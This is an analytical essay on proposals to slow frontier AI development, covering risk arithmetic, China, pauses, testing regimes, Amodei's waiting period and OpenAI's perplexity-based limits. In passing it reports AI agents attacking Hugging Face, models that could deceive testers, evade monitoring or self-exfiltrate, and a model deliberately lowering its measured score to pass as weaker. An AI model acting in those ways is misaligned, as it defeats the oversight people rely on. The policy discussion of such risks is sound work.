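The numbers here are illustrative. Take extinction as the harm and count only people now alive, so that L is 8 billion lives. Suppose that governments slow frontier AI by a year and that this removes a tenth of the risk, so r is 0.1. The delay could also lead to deaths, because AI might have helped to cure diseases sooner. Suppose that 1 million people die as a result, so C is 1 million. If p is 1%, slowing down saves 0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion lives on average, which is 8 million, more than the 1 million lost. The break-even probability is C divided by r × L, or 1 million divided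 by 800 million, which is one in 800.

| Probability of extinction (p) | Lives saved on average | If the delay costs 1 million lives | If the delay costs 30 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | Slow down | Slow down |
| 1% | 8 million | Slow down | Don't slow down |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | Don't slow down | Don't slow down |

Some people hold views close to the top and bottom rows. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Hubinger's estimate is above 10% within ten years. Trent, who writes a technology blog, thinks talk of existential risk serves as marketing for Anthropic. El Louadi gives no figure but would presumably belong in the bottom row or below it. For Hubinger and El Louadi, the drawbacks of delay hardly matter, and more argument about them will not change either one's mind.

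It matters a great deal in the middle row. The last column's loss of 30 million lives assumes that AI would soon have been preventing half of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths. That figure is high, but not absurd to somebody who shares Amodei's belief that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. High values of p and C tend to go together, because ending either disease or humanity would take an extraordinarily capable machine. Somebody who expects little from AI can put both numbers near zero.

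People argue less about r, although it has the least evidence behind it. The tenth in the example is a guess. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, which implies that r could be close to 1. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In January, though, he also warned that regulations often make the original problem worse. When that happens, r is negative, and the enormous size of L makes the measure look extremely harmful.

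Many writers on existential risk include in the loss, L, not only people alive today but everyone who would otherwise have been born, perhaps trillions of people. With a loss that large, almost any probability of disaster justifies almost any sacrifice, so the calculation can't show which precautions are worthwhile. The case for caution is more convincing if it holds when we count only the 8 billion people already here.

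### How much warning is enough?

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait and see. Waiting is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to build the institution. Amodei worries that a swarm of agents could seize the internet within 6 to 12 months. A new law and a new agency could easily take three years, as the European law did. If both figures are right, a government that starts after the warning would be at least two years late. With ten years' warning, waiting is sensible and would probably produce better rules.

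How early people want to act depends on how suddenly they expect the danger to arrive, so someone who thinks it fairly unlikely can still want to start sooner than someone who thinks it quite likely.

A less demanding option is to prepare the institution without using it yet. The employees' letter asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development but, as Mowshowitz stresses, did not ask anybody to slow down now. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Tim Fist and Saif Khan work, recommends that the United States and China use their talks on AI to prepare ways of verifying an agreement they have not yet made, and describes the aim as "option value". This would take some research and diplomacy, which might be worth doing even at a very low p. The work would not be quick, though. Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague at Carnegie, says the science of verification is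 "nascent" and nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

Frazier himself wants AI laws to include sunset clauses, which make a law lapse unless legislators renew it, and to require collecting data on whether the law works. An early rule that turned out to be silly would then do less harm, because it would not last.

### The dangers of caution

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, made the classic objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005), long before the present argument about AI. The strict version of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until somebody has shown that it is safe. Sunstein observed that this forbids regulation too, because regulation can also cause serious harm. Keeping a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease, and giving up nuclear power may mean burning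 more coal. Somebody who followed the rule could neither act nor refrain from acting. Sunstein thought that people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, usually the ones that come easily to mind.

A pause in AI development is open to this objection, since it might lead to deaths or hand power to a dictatorship. But the formula compares the harms of acting with those of not acting, rather than applying the strict rule. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which it can make sense to guard against the worst outcome when nobody can estimate its probability. Amodei's position is closer to this than to the strict rule. He calls building too fast "reckless", but he also considers the harm of not building, and in January he asked for rules that impose "the least burden necessary".

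The objection is stronger against anyone who thinks that any sacrifice is justified when humanity is at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, would answer it by saying that disaster is close to certain if anybody builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods. If that is right, they don't need a precautionary principle, any more than a person needs one to stay out of the path of a train.

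Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 argued against delay, claiming that any slowing of AI would cause deaths and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Amodei cannot easily dismiss this argument. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he gives this as a reason for his own urgency. The usual reply is that a delay postpones the benefits of AI, whereas extinction would eliminate them. That is true, but people who die during the delay would never receive those benefits, and an honest calculation has to include them.

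The strength of Andreessen's argument depends on the length of the delay. Even at the high estimate of 30 million lives a year, holding back a model for one month of testing would lose about 2.5 million lives, which is less than the 8 million weighed against them in the middle row of the table. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because one month would presumably also remove less of the risk than a year would, but it does mean that an argument against a long halt doesn't automatically apply to a short test.

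A lot of money is also at stake. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations for AI, and that a third of American wealth depends on the same shares. Those figures explain why politicians are nervous, but they don't measure what a slowdown would cost the economy. Share prices could fall a long way with a much smaller loss of goods and services, and they would probably also fall after a disaster with AI agents. Andreessen also suspects the advocates of caution of wanting to protect their own businesses, which could be true even if he were wrong about the harm delay would do.

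### Would slowing down help China?

Sacks mainly worries that China would not slow down if America did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the same worry, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applies the objection to Amodei's September essay. In the worked example, this amounts to claiming that r is small or negative, because American restraint would avert nothing if a less careful country built the dangerous system anyway.

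The advocates can't easily dismiss this, because it is their own argument about competition, applied to countries instead of companies. Amodei doesn't try to dismiss it. In January he wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. In his September essay, he therefore limits any slowdown by the democracies to the size of their lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei fears China could dominate them militarily if they slowed further, for example with AI-driven drones.

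The limit answers Sacks in principle, but it may leave very little time for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of that work would greatly reduce the risk, but if the lead is six months, his own rule allows only six months. He wants to lengthen the lead by denying China advanced chips, which would give the democracies a buffer to "spend" on building more carefully. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he argued that the future of DeepSeek, then the most capable Chinese developer, depended on how many chips it could get. Anthropic says the democracies hold "a substantial lead in compute". But a lead in chips is not the same as a lead in models, and Axios notes that downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap.

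The gap might not shrink as much as Sacks expects. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that slowing the American laboratories would probably also slow open models elsewhere, and that companies could hold back releases without slowing their internal work nearly as much. The essay presents this as speculation. Holding back releases would also leave much of the danger that Amodei describes, because it comes from models inside the laboratories.

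Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but he asks what it means to lead. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories. A government should fear specific gaps, such as being unable to detect or recover from a cyberattack, and a ranking of models doesn't reveal them. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time and tempt it to act against Taiwan. That is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which depends on keeping the lead while using some of it up.

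The objection has much less force against modest rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the best-known American safety bills of the time included a requirement that the biggest companies disclose documents such as their written standards for how their models should behave. Publishing such documents would not make a country lose an arms race. The objection is stronger against slowing frontier development itself, where China's attitude matters. China's foreign ministry called the September proposals "fearmongering". Singer expects that position to soften if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models, and the Center for American Progress wanted American negotiators to discuss the pace of development with China in September. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI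 incidents. A hotline doesn't slow development, but it is more than Amodei seemed to expect in January.

### A power strong enough to stop AI

Peter Thiel, once the main backer of Yudkowsky's institute, now makes a darker objection. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, and newspapers obtained recordings. Thiel argued that a modern Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about the end of the world and offering peace and safety in return for obedience. He said this figure would want to stop science, and he gave Yudkowsky as an example of the type of person he meant.

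The argument can be made without the theology. A body that could stop every dangerous AI project in the world would need to watch everyone capable of running one, and it might be impossible to remove. A permanent world tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. The calculation must then include a small probability of a second enormous loss, this one caused by the attempt to prevent the first. Advocates of caution have little ground to object, since their own argument relies on small probabilities of enormous losses.

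Amodei largely concedes that regulating AI could give governments dangerous power. In January he wrote that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state", and in June that AI could not safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wants any power to block a model limited to four named risks, with protection against political favouritism. But he also sees the risk of tyranny as a reason to regulate, since powerful AI might be the best tool for a tyrant ever made, and leaving it unregulated would not keep it out of a tyrant's hands.

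It is harder to say whether those limits would hold. Refusing to let a handful of companies release a model is similar to refusing to let an aircraft fly, and aviation regulators have not become tyrants. A permanent worldwide ban would be much closer to what Thiel describes, particularly if training a dangerous model became cheap enough for thousands of groups to try it. Even the narrow power deserves some suspicion, because Amodei, who designed it, has already said that stronger measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material.

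### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei objected to the six-month pause proposed in 2023 because he thought researchers could learn little from models too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone. He made a similar argument in January 2026, saying that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable" and that much more significant action would have to wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". But in September he wrote that the companies must slow down.

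He argued that extra time would now be useful because current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought it had become urgent for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the research that produces more AI, and had been advancing much faster as a result since about the summer. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face. Altman moved in the same direction for a slightly different reason. He said on a podcast that the companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against what the new models could do.

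The reversal was only partial. In the January essay, Amodei had already allowed for "a slight moderation", in which democracies would give up some of their lead to be more cautious, and in November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He had moved from thinking a real slowdown was hopeless to thinking a limited one was necessary. That is a large change for eight months, but it is well short of what Yudkowsky wants.

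His account of 2023 is also incomplete. Besides studying models, governments could have used the extra months to learn how to test them and to train people to do it, as the advocates' own argument about slow institutions suggests. In June 2026 Amodei complained that early government action was at least a year behind the technology, which is roughly the head start he had seen no use for. He can fairly answer that nobody in 2023 knew exactly what to test for, and that six months would not have been long enough for Congress to do anything. But the claim that models are now worth studying can't settle when to slow down, because next year's models will always be more worth studying than this year's. The case for the timing has to rest on the faster research and the incident.

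Acting against attacks by AI agents on computer systems is now a response to evidence, because such attacks have happened, and even Frazier's demand for proven risks would seem to allow some rules about them. Acting to prevent a takeover of the internet is still precaution, and even more so for extinction. The incident raised the probability that a capable swarm would do something terrible, since this one did things nobody wanted. It gave much less information about whether a stronger swarm would succeed, or whether defenders with better AI of their own would stop it. Amodei is reasoning from a small harm to a much larger one, as people do when they replace the wiring in a house after a small fire, but there are counts of how many small electrical fires turn into big ones and no similar counts for AI incidents.

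## What rules and institutions have they proposed?

Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to settle who has the authority to decide, what triggers the decision, and what it can stop, such as training or selling a model. The founders and institutes left most of this open in 2023. By the end of 2026, Amodei was proposing a waiting period measured in days, and OpenAI had offered a number for tracking how capable models are but had not said at what value anyone should stop.

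### The spring of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Besides Musk, they included Tallinn, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. If the laboratories didn't pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The signatories also wanted governments to track large stocks of computing power and make developers liable for the harm their systems cause.

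The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was imprecise, because nobody had agreed on how to compare the power of two models, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4. The signatories also did not explain what should happen if the safety rules were not ready after six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the request was far too small. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

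On 16 May, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. Licensing here means forbidding companies to train or release certain models without a government permit. He would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape, and require audits by independent experts.

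Altman also suggested some triggers, such as a model's ability to manipulate what people believe or to help create new biological agents. Governments are right to care about these abilities, but nobody can test a model for them until it exists, so a licence to train would also need a trigger that inspectors can see in advance, such as the amount of computing power. Christina Montgomery, who testified for IBM, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

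Six days later Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find such efforts. Companies would begin by voluntarily following rules that the agency might one day require, and individual countries would then adopt them. Models well below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

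The atomic agency can inspect only what governments allow, and it can't shut anything down. It reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have a veto. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, left the treaty on nuclear weapons and tested a bomb in 2006. The three OpenAI leaders didn't say what would happen to a country that refused inspection of its AI laboratories, and they set no threshold for inspection.

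A less noticed suggestion in the same post was that leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year". Altman had therefore already floated this kind of pacing in 2023, when models were much weaker, before he endorsed it in 2026.

On 30 May, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, which showed that the heads of three leading laboratories took the risk of extinction seriously enough to acknowledge it publicly. But the statement gave legislators no proposal to vote on, since it did not specify who should make decisions, what should trigger action or what should be stopped. This omission was largely deliberate, because it allowed people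 who disagreed about policy to sign.

### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement with a much stronger demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want the ban to stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such a system safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in".

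The signatories were an unusual political mix. They included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Wozniak, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not signed when the institute launched the statement.

The pause proposed in March 2023 would have ended after six months unless somebody extended it. The ban proposed in October 2025 would last until developers had won over both scientists and the public. This puts the burden of proof on developers and lets the public veto development even if scientists are satisfied. In a poll of American adults released by the institute, 64% wanted superintelligence to be delayed until it was proven safe or never developed at all. That is some evidence that the veto would matter, but the institute commissioned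 the poll, and people's answers about a machine nobody has seen may not be very stable.

Nobody had worked out who would certify a scientific consensus, or whether buy-in meant a poll, a referendum or an act of parliament. It is also unclear how researchers could become confident that a system is safe if the law forbids them to build it. Supporters can answer that people should study weaker systems first, and that if this never produces confidence, the ban is working as intended. People who believe superintelligence would cure most diseases will find that answer hard to accept.

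### Testing AI models like aircraft

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a fairly ordinary regulator. Until then Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency rules that would make companies disclose their safety procedures, test results and any critical incidents. Amodei argued that this was no longer enough, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity. He thought biological risks might soon follow. He based the proposed rules on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an aircraft's design before an airline can fly passengers in it.

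A qualified outsider would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency or, in what is known as a "regulatory market", for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model.

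This is far more detailed than anything from 2023. But the essay gives no figure for the computing threshold, which would need frequent revision in any case, since better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing. "Unacceptable" is also hard to apply. Aviation regulators can judge an aircraft against standards that engineers refined over decades of crashes, but nobody has comparable standards for a model that might deceive its testers.

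A more serious gap is that the June plan mainly covers release. A passenger jet harms hardly anyone while it sits in the factory, but a model can do harm before any customer uses it. A rule about releases might not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer. Amodei's later plans extend to activity inside the laboratory.

In the same essay, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition to coordinate these rules, share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. He hoped more countries would join as the benefits of membership grew. Until they did, most of the world would have little say over a technology he considers dangerous to everybody.

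### The employees ask for the tools

The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories according to its website, though counts vary slightly. It requested "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development in particular, meaning AI doing AI research, which the leading companies believed they might be close to achieving.

They wanted the world to have "the option to buy time" but proposed no limit or trigger. The tools for buying time would presumably include ways to measure progress and check that rivals were keeping to an agreement.

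Senior figures also signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Signing a request for a way to slow down did not commit anyone to using it, but some signatories would have to provide the measurements on which any agreement relied.

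### Three steps and a quick endorsement

In September Amodei turned the general wish into a plan with three steps, which he said did not have to happen strictly in order.

The first was embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei considered this the key to verification, since outsiders can't rely on a promise to slow down if only the company can see whether it has done so. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and he wanted governments to require it of other frontier companies. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

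In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that comparing the evaluators to bank supervisors makes the evaluators look stronger than they are. Karpf thought that Amodei's proposals had "the vague shape of a good idea" but failed in the details. Bank supervisors get results because a government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. Evaluators whom a company has invited in have no such power. Amodei lists checking, reporting and assessing as their jobs, but not stopping a training run. That gap would shrink if governments made the access compulsory, as he wanted, and attached penalties. Whether evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can be independent of it is a separate problem.

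In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is partly meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a pact among the biggest AI companies to develop more slowly could look much like a cartel. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify compliance.

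The endorsements came the same day. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. So the leaders were already under some pressure. Altman posted: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right", which Brewster (2026) used as the headline of a report on it. Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also agreed within hours, while Huang of Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

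It was remarkable that such bitter competitors agreed on anything so quickly. But Musk's three words don't commit SpaceXAI to letting an evaluator in, and agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" doesn't establish how fast is too fast. Altman came closer to a policy later that month, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

### A wait before AI builds the next AI

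On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

Companies would have to assess each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would then test the model. The government could block a release, as in the June plan, but now it could also block training and internal use. Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, to avoid what he called "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The fifth element would set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold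 unless safety and security had improved to match.

The newest proposal was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which ranges from models that help write code for filtering data to a future model that builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to reach the far end of that range. To stop companies before they reach it, he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.

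A 90-day wait delays progress by less than 90 days, because the company keeps using its older model. Suppose the new model would let researchers work twice as fast. In 90 days with the old model, they do what would take 45 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back by 45 days. If the new model makes them only 10% faster, the loss is about 8 days. The rule therefore slows ordinary progress very little and causes the longest delays when each model is a huge improvement on the last, which is when Amodei is worried.

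The proposal may still be too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled it for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Assuming that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, which he calls generous, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months. AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about 3.5 to 5 months later. These are medians of very wide distributions, from a model of a process nobody has yet observed, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The direction is still plausible, given the arithmetic above.

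Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one. He also supports letting the government block models. He expects endless disputes over whether a given model is safe enough, but he trusts the companies' own judgement less. Because of those disputes, he would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which is easier to measure than safety. His larger disagreement is over how long a slowdown must last. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate that deal, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

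The Swedish statistician Häggström (2026) criticised Amodei more harshly. After the September essay, he compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he changed the 50 to 85 after reading that Anthropic's own voluntary version of the wait would last 14 days. If six more generations of models lead to the level he fears, 14-day waits would add up to at most 12 weeks. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be much better, adding at most a year to a year and a half. The comparison assumes that the danger is close, and anyone who doubts that will consider even the 14-day wait prudent.

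### OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and that nobody pass a threshold without first showing that sufficient safeguards are in place. In a statement quoted in Landymore's (2026) *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits "can increase over time" as people gain confidence in the safety measures and as human abilities grow. He and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

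The educational technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a bit unfair, because a limit that moves only when somebody has met a safety condition can still stop a company for years. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In 2023 the two had wanted an international authority with inspectors, but three and a half years later, when models were far more capable, they proposed an agreement among laboratories.

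They did offer a number, which the earlier proposals lacked. The week before, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested perplexity as a common measure of how capable models are.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well those predictions turn out on text the model has not seen. Call the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next p₁, p₂ and so on, up to pₙ. Then

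log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and the perplexity itself is e raised to that power. Lower scores are better.

On a passage of four tokens, one model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.83 equally likely options. A better model gave all four correct tokens a probability of 1/2. Its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is exactly 2.

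OpenAI's real scores happen to lie in about the same range. They measure how well models predict unseen computer code, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

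He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to the programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method he expects to become less reliable. This is the clearest trigger that anyone at a frontier company has offered for a limit on capability itself. A laboratory can calculate perplexity without deciding whether the model is "dangerous", and the score also reflects gains from more efficient methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

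### Why perplexity could mislead

The simplest difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its score per token lower. Suppose two models find the same passage equally hard, with the logarithms adding up to 80. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their scores are 0.80 and 0.57, although neither predicts any better. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this difficulty, but the companies would also have to agree on the test text and keep it out of their training data.

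On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied more fully in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thanked Pachocki for the data, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. He then gave three reasons for not basing a limit on this measure.

The first is that perplexity describes only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a later stage when developers reward the model for the results they want on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, includes his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined scale of capability. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than the later o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would have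 stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

OpenAI's own curve supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed little difference on it between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would apparently have missed most of that progress. Pretraining then improved sharply in 2026. Mowshowitz still considers the measure highly useful, and mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

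Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its score worse on purpose without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in a hundred contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of one in a million, its log-perplexity rises by about 0.14. A model that would have scored 0.70 would score 0.84 instead and pass as a much weaker one. Inspectors might well catch such a crude trick, but subtler ones are possible.

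The third objection is that if the rules restrict only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models with goals nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, or practice settings, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites a related point from Kaplan's post, that laboratories could use the time below a limit to find better training methods.

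These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had not proposed that. He wrote of "other measurements", and he had already acknowledged that his measure misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between laboratories. He also admitted that nobody knows how low the score can go, since some text is unpredictable. Larsen and his co-authors conclude that a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of pacing, and could be part of a larger system.

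Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks such measures would fit with Amodei's waiting period. Anthropic had proposed something similar in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it published figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Some of these measures are more closely tied to the danger than perplexity is, but they are harder to define and easier to dispute, so the two companies will probably need both kinds if they ever agree on a limit.

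The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Date | Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | What could stop | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Six-month pause | Laboratories, then governments | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training | How to compare models; what follows the pause |
| May 2023 | Licensing agency | A US agency | A certain scale of capabilities | Unlicensed AI efforts | The exact threshold |
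| May 2023 | International authority | A body like the atomic agency | A threshold of capability or computing power | Some deployment | The threshold; countries that refuse |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | Nobody | None | Nothing | All policy |
| October 2025 | Ban on superintelligence | Not stated | Any development of superintelligence | Development, until science and the public agree | Who judges the two conditions |
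| June 2026 | Aviation-style testing | US government, after outside tests | Computing power, then test results | Release | The computing figure; what risk is unacceptable |
| July 2026 | Employees' request for pacing tools | US government and international partners | None yet | Nothing yet | When to use the tools |
| September 2026 | Three-step plan | Companies, then governments | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Progress beyond the agreed rate | How to verify a deal with authoritarian states |
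| November 2026 | Outline of a law in five elements | US government | Test results, capability thresholds, or a much more capable model | Training, internal use and release; use in AI research for 60 to 90 days | How to measure capability |
| November 2026 | Evolving limits on superintelligence | Laboratories, by agreement | Perplexity and other measurements | Progress past each threshold | The first limit, the inspector and the penalty |

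## What did they do when laws were proposed?

A company risks very little by calling for regulation in general, but supporting a bill is a bigger commitment because a bill has definitions, fines and a start date. Since 2022, legislators in Europe, California, New York, Illinois and Washington have written bills covering frontier AI, and the companies have taken sides on most of them.

### How technology founders usually see regulation

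Most technology founders dislike regulation, including those who are otherwise on the left. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) reports a survey of founders and chief executives from the last week of February 2017. The researchers contacted 4,245 people chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry. Of these, 691 (16%) replied, and the researchers excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most of the remaining respondents were millionaires. The researchers surveyed about 1,150 political donors and 1,636 members of the public at the same time.

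Three quarters of the founders surveyed had supported Hillary Clinton for president, and 82% wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and their answers on regulation overall were closest to those of Republican donors. When given four combinations of views on regulation and redistribution, 60% of the founders chose taxing the wealthy to pay for social programmes while not regulating business tightly, compared with 35% of Democratic donors and 21% of Republican donors. Only about a fifth of the founders wanted tight regulation.

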